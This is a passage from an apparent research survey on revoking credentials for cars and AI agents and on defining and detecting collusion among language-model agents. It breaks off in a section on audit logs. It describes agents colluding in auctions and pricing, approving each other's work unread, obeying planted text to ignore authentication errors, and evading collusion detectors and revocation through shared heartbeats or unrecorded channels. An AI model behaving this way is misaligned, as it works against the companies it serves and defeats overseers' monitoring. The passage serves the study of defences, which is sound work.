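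If each supplier were equally likely to win each contract, regardless of who won the others, the two would alternate perfectly with a probability of 2 × (1/2)^10, or about one in 500. A buyer that examined 1,000 pairs of honest suppliers would therefore expect about two pairs to alternate perfectly by chance. Alternation can also have an innocent explanation, such as a supplier bidding high because it is still busy with the last contract.

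A useful report would therefore include all the bids, the contracts on which the pattern did not appear, and the number of other supplier pairs the buyer had examined. The authority could then ask the suppliers for their costs, order books and agents' instructions. Unlike the signed bids, those records would show whether the losing bidder had a reason to bid high.

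## Revoking credentials and stopping the participant

Suppose the misbehavior authority has decided that Mallory's car sends false positions and that other cars should ignore it. The authority can't switch off her radio remotely, but it can try to make her signatures useless. Premise 5 is that making a participant's signatures useless stops the participant.

Revocation requires a decision to end a credential early, whereas expiry happens automatically on the date the issuer wrote into the certificate. An authority can also refuse to issue new certificates, but this doesn't affect those a car already has. Physically stopping a participant would mean taking the car off the road or, for an agent, shutting down the computer it runs on. A revoked car can still drive and transmit, so *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs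 by measuring revocation from the authority's decision until other cars stop accepting the revoked car's messages.

### A list of revoked cars

In active revocation, the US approach, every car is sent a certificate revocation list (CRL). To put Mallory's car on it, the misbehavior authority starts from one reported certificate. The pseudonym authority looks up the request behind that certificate, and the registration authority uses the request to blacklist the car's enrollment certificate, so the car gets no new certificates. The two linkage authorities then release the car's current seeds, from which anyone can calculate the car's linkage values. The misbehavior authority signs and publishes a CRL containing the seeds. Cars can download the list or receive it from roadside units or satellite radio, and they reject any message whose certificate contains one of the calculated values.

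One entry covers a car's whole three-year supply of 3,120 certificates. Brecht and colleagues estimate that 10,000 entries take up about 400 KB, or 40 bytes each. Their design lists certificates without linkage values individually, by eight-byte identifier. Listing the certificates for Mallory's car that way would take about 25 KB, more than 600 times as much.

The list could still be too large for some cars to store. Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries. If the authorities revoked 0.1 percent of 300 million vehicles, the list would have 300,000 entries and take up about 12 MB. A car with the minimum storage could keep only one entry in 30. Brecht and colleagues suggest labeling entries by location or severity so that each car can keep the ones most relevant to it, but they had not settled how to do this.

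Twelve megabytes is little for a modern computer, so manufacturers could solve the storage problem. But a car that kept all 300,000 entries would also have to calculate six million linkage values a week, and Scopelliti and colleagues object that this delays the decision whether to accept a message.

Delivering the revocation is a more basic problem. If Bob's car has no connection for a month, it can keep accepting messages from Mallory's car throughout, so there is no fixed limit on how long a revocation takes. Mallory has no reason to reconnect, because she already has up to three years of certificates.

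A car revoked by mistake also loses its privacy once its seeds are public. Brecht and colleagues provide no way to undo a revocation except to enroll the car again from the beginning.

### Letting certificates run out

In passive revocation, the European approach, the authorities keep an internal list of revoked long-term certificates and refuse to issue new short-lived certificates to the cars that hold them. Cars don't need a copy of the list, so only the issuing authorities have to cooperate.

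The car's certificates work until they expire, so the delay depends on how many it has stored. If Mallory had collected enough for three months, other cars could believe her for that long. She can't extend this period by going offline, but an honest car that stays offline too long also runs out of certificates and can no longer send valid messages.

Smaller stocks of certificates would shorten the delay but require cars to connect more often. Scopelliti and colleagues consider it infeasible for the authorities to replace every car's certificates every few minutes. In some designs, cars store certificates in advance but need a code to activate them. Scopelliti and colleagues find that these designs also leave a long gap between the decision to revoke and the car's removal.

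### Hardware that stops signing

Self-revocation happens inside the revoked car and relies on a trusted component, the protected hardware that holds the car's keys. In REWIRE, an earlier proposal by Förster and colleagues, the authority broadcasts an order that names a pseudonym, and the trusted component that owns the pseudonym deletes all its keys. But the order reaches this component through the car's main computer, which Mallory controls and can program to drop it. REWIRE therefore also uses regular keep-alive messages, and the component deletes its keys if they stop arriving. Scopelliti and colleagues point out that Mallory could pass on the keep-alive messages and drop only the order.

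They solve this with a heartbeat, a signed message that their authority regularly broadcasts, containing the current time and a short list of pseudonyms to revoke. The trusted component takes the time from the latest heartbeat because Mallory could change a clock in the car. It puts this time on every message it signs, and receivers reject messages older than a set limit, *T*. If Mallory's computer passes on a heartbeat that lists her pseudonym, the component stops signing. If her computer withholds the heartbeats, the component's time stops advancing, and receivers soon reject its messages as too old.

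The longest possible delay follows in three steps:

1. The authority revokes the car at time *t*. Mallory withholds every later heartbeat, so the latest time her component can put on a message is *t*.
2. A receiver rejects such messages once its own time has passed *t* + *T*.
3. The receiver's time also comes from heartbeats and may be up to *T* behind the authority's. The last receiver therefore stops believing Mallory by *t* + 2*T*.

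Mallory might try to wait until the authority removes her pseudonym from the list. To prevent this, a component locks itself if it receives any message timestamped more than *T* ahead of its own clock. The authority can therefore remove each pseudonym after *T*, which keeps the list short.

Scopelliti and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They assumed an attacker who controls the network and everything in the car except the trusted component. The proof covers the second step for any value of *T*. For the third step, the proof also relies on honest cars receiving heartbeats often enough, because a receiver that got no heartbeats and heard only from Mallory's car could keep accepting its messages.

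They then simulated 400 vehicles for two hours, 10 percent of them malicious. The authority sent a heartbeat every second and revoked a pseudonym every ten seconds, more than 600 in all. The simulation dropped 40 percent of the heartbeats and delayed another 40 percent to imitate a very bad network. *T* was 30 seconds, so no revocation should have taken longer than 60 seconds.

The median delay before a revocation took effect was 17 seconds when the revoked car's computer passed on every heartbeat, and 32 seconds when it dropped those that listed its own pseudonyms. In the second case, 99 percent of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. Letting receivers use the list in the heartbeat as a small certificate revocation list reduced the median to 20 seconds. Encrypting the heartbeats also helped, because the attacker couldn't tell which ones to drop and often locked its own component by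 guessing wrong. These figures exclude pseudonyms whose last accepted message came before the revocation.

A larger *T* allows for worse connections but slows revocation. With *T* at 15 minutes, a revoked car could stay active for half an hour. A smaller *T* increases the risk that an honest car in a rural area will miss too many heartbeats and lock itself, after which the authorities have to restore it. A car that has been off for a long time must get the current time and check its status before it can send messages again.

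| | CRL (US) | Expiry (Europe) | Self-revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Five authorities and every receiver | The issuing authorities | The authority, the receivers and the revoked car's trusted component |
| How long others may believe a revoked car | Until each receiver has the list | Until its last certificate expires | At most 2*T*, if receivers get heartbeats |
| If the revoked car disconnects | It can still deceive cars without the list | It can continue until its certificates run out | Its messages become too old |
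| If an honest car disconnects | It may believe revoked cars | It may run out of certificates | It may lock itself |

### Short-lived credentials for agents

Brecht and colleagues note that cars would not need CRLs if they could request new certificates often enough. Most agents can request them that often. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. If the authority refuses to renew an agent's token, the current one expires within about five minutes. The renewals slow honest agents down a little. According to the proposal, a token is very hard to revoke early if receivers check it without contacting anyone.

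Software can send many requests in five minutes. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that even a 60-second delay, the limit in the vehicle simulation, would allow about 6,000 unauthorized requests at 100 requests a second, though that rate is fast for a language-model agent.

Sub-agents may keep working after the parent agent that created them has stopped. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) makes each sub-agent's credential depend on a heartbeat that the parent signs, for example every ten seconds. The sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it uses a service. The service checks the heartbeat with the parent's public key and its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact an authority. If the service accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, the sub-agents lose access within about 40 seconds of the parent's last heartbeat, plus any clock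 error.

Deochake tested this with five GPT-4o-mini agents that were using tools when their parent was shut down. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made another 175 calls in the 45 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, planted text told an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent obeyed and kept trying, but the service refused all ten of its calls.

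Deochake's scheme cannot detect misconduct, so somebody has to notice it and stop the parent. If a thief has copied the parent's key, they can keep producing heartbeats until every service rejects the key. The scheme is also weaker against collusion than against a single faulty agent. The parent revokes a sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all sub-agents share the same heartbeat, so a colluding sibling that still receives it could pass it to the revoked sub-agent, and the service would accept it.

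*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware that is a closer counterpart to the car's trusted component. Locking the hardware would stop an agent from signing, but the model could still run, and its operator could connect it to another key.

### Withdrawing one delegation

An agent may have permission from several sources. Suppose a company's purchasing agent and maintenance agent both use the same search agent, which passes some of its work to a translation agent at another company. The first company then withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation to the search agent.

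A system that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the search agent, even though the maintenance agent is still entitled to use it. A system could also revoke too little. If the purchasing agent was the search agent's only source of permission, both the search agent and the translation agent should lose access, but a system that covers only the first company would leave the translation agent's access in place.

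Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result as the agents that had a chain of permission before the withdrawal and have none after it:

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here *G* is the network of delegations, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to an original source of authority by an unbroken chain. The backslash means "without". If the company withdraws several delegations at once, the system has to remove them all before it recalculates. Withdrawing either the purchasing agent's or the maintenance agent's delegation alone leaves the search agent active, so a system that processed each withdrawal separately would never revoke the search agent. In tests on random networks, this mistake left at least one agent active in about 21 percent of cases.

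The VERA researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input on LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the correct result in only 36 percent of cases, and revoking only within one organization did in 49 percent. VERA was always correct, but its rule also defines the correct answer, so this mainly confirms that the software follows the rule. The researchers designed the workflows themselves and did not specify how everyone who needs to know about a withdrawal would find out.

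This rule works when a company no longer needs a service, but not when a search agent has been colluding, because the maintenance agent's delegation would keep the search agent active. The authority would have to revoke the search agent itself.

### When the message arrives but nothing changes

Agents often use tools through a gateway, a program that checks their permissions and may store the result for later requests. If it does, a revocation has no effect until the gateway replaces the stored result.

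Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice, and gets an acknowledgment from the recipient. The recipient stores the notice, the gateways begin to enforce it, and no forbidden action takes effect afterwards. The first four stages can succeed while an agent keeps working as before.

To demonstrate this, the researchers set up eight gateways on a network of 16 cloud machines, with two receivers each passing revocations to four gateways. They then cut one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, but 112 of the next 225 calls went through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second installation. The test had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four disconnected gateways, so the result doesn't indicate how often such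 failures occur.

The researchers also tested an agent that could choose its next step. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini and worked on ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the gateways worked properly, they refused all 31 later calls. With the faulty connection, all 344 later calls went through, and 145 of them changed a file or database.

An authority should therefore ask every gateway for confirmation and check that forbidden actions have stopped. Broadcasting a CRL has the same weakness, because it doesn't show which cars have received the list.

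### What a revoked agent leaves behind

Work that an agent has already handed to another system may continue after the agent loses its credentials. Suppose a purchasing agent places an order for pumps in a supplier's queue just before its company revokes the agent's credentials. The company cancels the task, the token stops working and the agent's program exits, but the supplier's system can still ship the pumps. Zhu and Wang (2026) give a similar example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* and point out that cancellation in both MCP and A2A is a request to stop and does not guarantee that the work has stopped.

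One proposed method places a barrier at every service that could still act on the old permission. Each service reports what it had accepted before the barrier went up, and the method also accounts for messages in transit between services. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate" rather than "stopped". In tests, scheduled work still went ahead when a task was canceled or its authority withdrawn without the barrier, but the barrier blocked it. The method covers only registered services and can't reverse anything already done.

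Revoking an agent's credential doesn't delete the model's weights, so the operator can start another copy and, if the registry allows it, obtain a new key within minutes. An authority that issues credentials to cars can prevent a revoked car from enrolling again because it knows which device it enrolled. To do the same for agents, a registry would have to recognize the operator behind the new copy.

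Revoking an agent's credentials also doesn't erase the information it has shared. If two suppliers' agents have already exchanged next month's prices, the remaining agent still has the other supplier's prices. The revoked agent's replacement may read its predecessor's notes and continue the arrangement without sending any messages.

Colluding agents can also ignore a revocation and keep accepting each other's messages. A certificate revocation list works in vehicle networks because honest cars reject the listed certificates, and a gateway works because it controls something the agent needs. Revocation can keep colluding agents from signing contracts, spending money or changing files, but stopping their conversation requires control over the computers or network they use.

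An operator can cut off an agent's access to tools more easily if the agent never holds the credentials itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes requests on the agent's behalf. The operator can then block the agent at the intermediary, but this helps little if the operator is part of the collusion.

### An instance, an operator or a model

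Suppose a software company runs 200 agents for its clients, and two of them, a coding agent and a reviewing agent, have been approving each other's work without checking it. All 200 use the same model, which 10,000 agents use worldwide. An authority could revoke the credentials of those two agents, of every agent the company runs, or of every agent that uses the model.

| What the authority revokes | Agents that lose access | Of these, not involved | How the collusion could resume |
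|---|---|---|---|
| The two instances | 2 | 0 | The company starts two new copies |
| The operator | 200 | 198 | The owner registers another company |
| The model | 10,000 | 9,998 | An operator gives a false model name |

Revoking individual instances does the least harm to others, though it can still harm an innocent user. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this on a group of attacking agents, each with its own signed identity. The defenders planted a fake credential and revoked any agent that used it. They caught three agents and refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. In another run, a legitimate agent that had the correct key used the planted credential anyway and lost its access too.

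Revoking the operator's credentials makes sense if the operator told its agents to collude, or keeps replacing revoked agents with new ones that also collude. But the clients of the other 198 agents would lose service through no fault of their own. If the operator were a large hosting company, this could affect thousands of unrelated businesses.

Revoking the credentials of every agent that runs a particular model might be justified if the model tends to collude, since new copies would probably behave the same way. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a comparable case in which a security flaw in one manufacturer's component requires the authority to revoke many vehicles at once. For agents, the authority would need reliable evidence of which model each one runs. A name in a certificate doesn't prove this, because a dishonest operator could name a different model and avoid revocation, while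 honest operators would lose their agents.

An attacker would also want the power to revoke a whole model. Brecht and colleagues limit a similar risk by tying each certificate to a particular series of revocation lists. An attacker who takes over the body that issues one series can falsely revoke only the devices assigned to that series. Agent registries could divide their powers in the same way, so that an attacker who took over the registry for one industry could not shut out a model everywhere.

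## What counts as collusion among language-model agents, and how it is measured

An authority must establish that two agents colluded before it revokes their credentials. Premise 3, that a checker can detect misbehavior from the messages, is harder to satisfy for a group than for a single sender. Colluding agents may send only true, signed and permitted messages, unlike a misbehaving car, which sends false or unauthorized ones.

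### Two purchasing agents that tell the truth

Suppose a supplier auctions a lot of 400 surplus pumps, with an opening price of $80 each. Company A has told its purchasing agent to pay at most $100 per pump, and company B has set a limit of $96. If the agents compete, the price rises until B's agent drops out, and A's agent pays about $96 per pump. The auction rules require bidders to set their bids independently but don't forbid them to talk. The two agents often write to each other because their companies share a delivery service, and neither company has told its agent to keep its limit secret.

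Before the auction, A's agent writes that its limit is $100, and B's agent replies that its own is $96. Both now know that A's agent would win. B's agent stays out, A's agent gets the pumps for $80, and at the next auction A's agent stays out in return. The supplier loses about $16 per pump, or $6,400.

Both messages are true and correctly signed, and both agents had permission to send them. The agents broke the rules when B's agent decided not to bid, and that decision produced no message.

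The same sale at $80 could also come about in other ways:

| What happened | What it is |
|---|---|
| The agents exchanged their limits, and B's agent stayed out in return for a later favor | Collusion |
| The companies asked to bid jointly, and the supplier agreed | Legitimate cooperation |
| B's agent falsely gave its limit as $120, so A's agent gave up and B's agent won | One agent deceiving another |
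| Both agents run the same model, and both mistook the pumps for used ones worth $80 | Shared error |
| Over many auctions, each agent learned that outbidding the other only raised prices for both, and stopped doing it | Tacit collusion |

An auditor can't distinguish these cases by the price, and can distinguish only some of them by the messages. The deception involved a false statement, which company B's written limit would expose. The joint bidders might have exchanged the same messages as the colluders, so to tell them apart an auditor would need to know whether the supplier had agreed. In the last two cases, there may be no messages between the agents.

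### Defining collusion

Under the earlier definition, collusion requires both coordination and an aim that conflicts with the principals' task or rules. Both companies accepted the auction rules when they registered to bid, so a secret arrangement between their agents conflicts with those rules even if it saves the companies money. Agents that independently make the same mistake are not colluding, because they aren't coordinating. An agent that deceives another is not colluding with it either, because the two don't share an aim.

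Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a mathematical definition in 2023. It compares two ways a group of agents could behave, π and π′. The second is weakly collusive relative to the first if

*U*ⱼ(π′) > *U*ⱼ(π) for every colluder *j*, and *U*ᵢ(π′) < *U*ᵢ(π) for every victim *i*.

Here *U* is an agent's utility, a number that measures how well it does by its own standards. Collusion is strong if, in addition, no agent could do better under either π or π′ by changing only its own behavior. The definition does not require secrecy or proof of intent. In the pump example, B's agent gains nothing from the first auction, so the definition applies only if one counts both auctions together.

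In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) object that language models may not have consistent utilities. They also argue that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, should decide which actions are harmful. Under their definition, two or more agents collude if they have all communicated with one another, directly or through others, and this communication leads each of them to take a harmful action.

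Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the agents would have acted differently without the messages. Testing this for the auction would mean rerunning B's agent without the message from A's agent to see whether it bids. Company B could do this with a copy of its agent, but the supplier could not. Because such reruns are often impossible, Rose and colleagues require only a correlation between communication and harmful action. This makes their definition easier to apply, but it could include agents that talked about deliveries and then both did something harmful for unrelated reasons.

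### Collusion as a loss to the team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion by its effect on a team that is supposed to cooperate. Each agent chooses from a limited set of actions, and a formula, *F*ₙ, gives the team's score for any combination of choices. This is the shared objective. A coalition *S* may have a hidden objective of its own, *F*꜀. The coalition's choices are collusive if they cost the team at least a threshold amount, Δ:

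*F*ₙ(*x*\*) − *F*ₙ(*x*ₛ, *x*ᵣ) ≥ Δ

The first term is the team's score for the cooperative outcome, *x*\*. The second is its score when the coalition chooses *x*ₛ and everyone else chooses *x*ᵣ, as they would have without collusion. Since the best possible outcome is often unknown, Nakamura and colleagues allow *x*\* to be the outcome the same team reaches when nobody colludes.

Suppose a company has a coding agent, a reviewing agent and a documentation agent. The documentation agent adds 3 points to the team's score whatever the other two do. The hidden objective of the coding and reviewing agents is to close as many tasks per day as possible.

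| Coding agent | Reviewing agent | Team's score | Tasks closed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | Checks the code | 13 | 2 |
| Works carefully | Approves it unread | 11 | 3 |
| Rushes | Checks the code | 9 | 3 |
| Rushes | Approves it unread | 5 | 10 |

The team scores 13 points when the agents cooperate. If the coding agent rushes and the reviewing agent approves everything unread, the team scores 5, a loss of 8 points. With the threshold Δ set at 5, this counts as collusion, but the two middle rows, with losses of 2 and 4, do not.

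Agents may also care about both objectives. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, so that the coalition tries to maximize (1 − λ)*F*ₙ + λ*F*꜀. At λ = 0.4, careful work with a real review is worth 8.6 to the pair and rushing with a sham review is worth 7.0. At λ = 0.6, the values are 6.4 and 8.0. The pair does better by colluding when λ is above 0.5.

However, the formula measures damage, which can have causes other than collusion. A hasty coding agent and a careless reviewer that had never coordinated would also lose the team 8 points. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the auditor already knows which agents form the coalition.

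A coalition can also benefit without lowering the team's score. To detect this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently if the other agents' choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If two colluders each missed out on 1 point and the others each missed out on 3, the coalition advantage is 2.

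This second measure proved useful in a simulated hospital, where some agents ran departments and one distributed scarce supplies. Some coalitions were instructed to increase their own reward without changing the hospital's total. When such a coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, the total was about the same as with honest agents, but the coalition usually got more reward than the other agents, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have missed the collusion.

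### Nineteen models and a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues used three environments: the hospital, a software team dividing up tickets, and a group scheduling meetings. In the software team, each agent could claim one ticket. The team's score rose with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and fell if agents took work that didn't suit their skills or claimed the same ticket twice. The agents discussed their plans before acting.

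To test whether agents would collude without being told to, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The agents' instructions stayed the same, and nothing suggested that they should use the channel differently from the public one. The researchers compared each model's behavior with and without the channel. In another condition, they told the two agents to maximize their joint reward.

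The researchers measured the results in two ways. The first measure, coalition advantage, depended only on what the agents did. For the second, a language model, GPT-5.4, rated the agents' conversations from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5. Three people also rated 36 of the conversations, and GPT-5.4 agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did.

| Change with the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
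|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A higher coalition advantage in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because about half the models would show one by chance even if it had none. Averaged over all 19 models with ordinary instructions, the advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The judge's score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

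The private channel therefore reliably changed what agents wrote, but not their actions. Agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't favor the coalition, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Lack of opportunity doesn't seem to explain this, since colluding agents running Kimi-K2 gained little even when they chose their tickets first and better choices were available.

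Some models may be exceptions. The researchers retested GPT-4.1-mini with 50 random starting points instead of 10, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for the large effect it showed in the first test.

It is also debatable whether the agents with ordinary instructions were planning collusion. In one private message the researchers quote as an example, an agent claims a task, suggests that its partner take another, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A helpful colleague might write the same thing. The judge's scale describes a score of 2 as "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation", and an average rise of half a point could partly reflect more coordination of this kind. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having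 an additional place to talk.

Monitoring the channel did help when the agents had instructions to favor themselves. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, a monitor read the private messages and showed the whole team any evidence of a coalition. The coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. This worked because the monitor could read every private message.

### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. Each agent was instructed to maximize its firm's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, so reading messages would not have helped an auditor detect collusion.

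The researchers wrote the formula for customer demand, which let them calculate two reference prices. If both firms charged 1.47, neither could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The original experiments used GPT-4, and Fish and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The GPT-5.2 agents charged an average of 1.79 over the last 50 rounds.

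The wording of the instructions strongly affected the prices that GPT-4 agents set. One version repeated the instruction to protect profits, and another included the point that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to prices near the monopoly level and sometimes above it. A firm could choose such wording without intending to fix prices.

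To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans each agent wrote for its next round. In some plans, agents warned against starting a price war. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings, and had the agent choose a price again. It charged substantially more than it had originally, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a competitor did and to keep them lower for several rounds, which made undercutting less attractive.

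An auditor with a complete record of the messages between these agents would have only a list of genuine prices. The agents' private plans would reveal more, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans from the main experiment mentioned a price war.

Economists often call this algorithmic collusion, a term they use whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. It doesn't fit the definition based on principals' aims very well, because the agents did what their firms asked and customers paid the higher prices. The definition by Rose and colleagues might cover it, since they count observing another agent's past actions as a form of communication. In such cases, an auditor has no agreement to intercept, and there is no message that an honest recipient could report.

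High prices of this kind may be easier to disrupt than an explicit agreement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents and 36 percent with three, but only 3 percent with five. Pairing a language model with an older type of pricing algorithm kept prices near the competitive level, because the older algorithm could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Language models can also collude by communicating with each other, as they did in an Andon Labs experiment that Fish and colleagues mention.

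### Detecting collusion from text and from inside the model

Some researchers look for collusion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, rather than in its messages. They use probes, which are small programs trained to recognize a property, such as dishonesty, from these numbers.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which two of four agents secretly worked toward a particular decision. They then tested the probes on other tasks, including blackjack games in which one agent used ordinary table talk to tell another when to bet more. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The best method for each of four models reached 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. By comparison,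 a Claude Sonnet judge that read the conversations and had seen examples from the committees caught 11 of 20 collusive runs.

In these tests, however, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore asked whether probes detect the decision to collude or only the instruction. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice between two options for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to push the option with weaker evidence. The 1,900 comparison runs included ordinary committees, agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, and agents that received the same secret instructions along with a note that they had decided to refuse.

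The table shows the share of collusion attempts each detector caught before the vote, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of the comparison runs.

| Detector | What it examines | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | Activations | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | Activations | 45% |
| Two language-model judges | Public discussion | 10% and 25% |
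| Two trained text classifiers | Agents' messages | 18% and 20% |
| Probe from Rose and colleagues | Activations | 7% |
| Classifier using the option each agent argued for | Public discussion | 5% |

The best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but most of its success came from recognizing the secret instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed that instruction and the private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe from Rose and colleagues did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers, even with the instruction present. A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its description, flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

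This matters because an honest agent can receive an invitation to collude. If A's agent proposes that B's agent stay out of the auction and B's agent refuses, a detector of this kind might flag both. The detector could still help a company discover that someone had planted collusive instructions in a web page its agents read.

The probe trained on freely choosing agents is closer to what an auditor wants. Those agents all had the same instructions, so the probe had to learn something about the choice itself. It kept an AUROC of 0.73 when the researchers removed the instructions. However, it missed more than half of the attempts, and training it on more examples didn't help.

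If collusion is rare, most of the probe's alarms would be false. With one colluding committee in 1,000, only about 4 percent of alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold that falsely flags 0.1 percent of honest committees would raise that to about 19 percent, but the probe would then catch only 24 percent of collusion attempts.

Text-based detectors had little evidence to use, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the coalition's option before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, but an auditor would still want to know about them. After the vote, simply checking whether anyone had voted for the coalition's option gave an AUROC of 0.99. The researchers' definition of success made a high score easier to reach, since they counted an attempt as successful only if every colluder had voted for that option. In practice, an auditor also usually wouldn't know which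 option a coalition wanted.

Agents may also start to collude without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman simulated one form of this by training the collusive goal into a model, so that nothing in its input mentioned collusion. The best probe still scored these agents higher than honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold from the earlier tests, it flagged every collusive run but also 21 to 28 percent of the honest ones. The probe trained on free choices had no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the collusive runs.

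The evidence is mixed for collusion that arises on its own. Rose and colleagues tested their detectors on 229 such cases, only two of which contained an open statement of the plan, and found that what the probes had learned transferred only partly. In a different set, where the agents discussed their collusion openly, Mohsin and Rahman's best probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting program reached an AUROC of 0.89. An auditor with access to both text and activations should probably use both.

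Agents that know about a detector can make it less effective. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a detector was examining their messages and internal states, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87 to 71 percent, and to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the detector's threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not test agents trained to evade the detector.

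Colluders may not need to arrange anything privately beforehand. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents could recognize willing partners through ordinary-looking public discussion, and that monitors often missed it.

### What an auditor would need

The experiments depended on information that an auditor of real agents would often lack:

| Measure | What the researchers had | What an auditor may lack |
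|---|---|---|
| Loss to the team | A formula for the team's score, a run without collusion, and the names of the coalition's members | All three, especially if the agents work for different companies |
| Judge of conversations | Every message, including private ones | Access to all the channels the agents use |
| Price above the competitive level | The firms' costs and the formula for demand | Reliable estimates of either |
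| Probe | Activations of every agent, and labeled examples of collusion | Access to models that other companies run |

The probes are of little use between companies, because a company that buys access to a closed model usually can't examine its activations, let alone those of a competitor's agent. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a detection method that works without access to other organizations' models, and analyzes when such detection must fail.

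Competing bidders don't have a shared objective either. The supplier wants a high price and each buyer wants a low one, so there is no single score to subtract a loss from. An auditor could instead use the price under honest bidding as the reference, but would need to know the companies' limits to calculate it.

Within one company, an operator can make up for some of the missing information with a test. If it suspects that its reviewing agent favors a particular coding agent, it could prepare 20 pieces of code with known bugs, randomly submit half under the coding agent's name and half under an unfamiliar name, and count how many bugs the reviewer finds under each. If the reviewer normally finds 80 percent of such bugs, the chance that it would find two or fewer of the ten under the coding agent's name is less than one in 10,000. The test doesn't require a known optimum or access to the model's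 activations, and it helps to rule out shared error because the same kinds of bugs appear under both names. But it wouldn't show whether the two agents had reached an understanding or the reviewer had come to trust a familiar name.

In the pump auction, an auditor could start with the bids and the two signed messages, then ask both companies for the limits they had set. Limits of $100 and $96 would make a sale at $80 suspicious. Company B might reply that it had bought pumps elsewhere that morning and no longer needed the lot, and the auditor would have to check that against its purchase records.

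## Whether the audit record contains every message

The auditor of the pump auction could start from two signed messages in which the agents told each other their limits. If the agents had exchanged those limits over an unrecorded channel, the auditor would have had only a low price and some messages about deliveries. Premise 6 is that the audit record contains the messages through which agents coordinate.

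A record has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since the system wrote it. It is complete if it has an entry for every message the agents sent, and legible if the auditor can understand the entries. Suppose company A's agent writes to another agent, "Our limit is $100." If someone later changes the stored figure to $80, the record loses its integrity. If the message never reaches the log, the record is incomplete. If the agent instead writes, "Same as Tuesday's delivery," and both agents know this means $100, the record can have integrity and be complete without being legible.

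### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Logging software can make changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions and logs the decisions, entry number *k* includes a hash calculated as follows:

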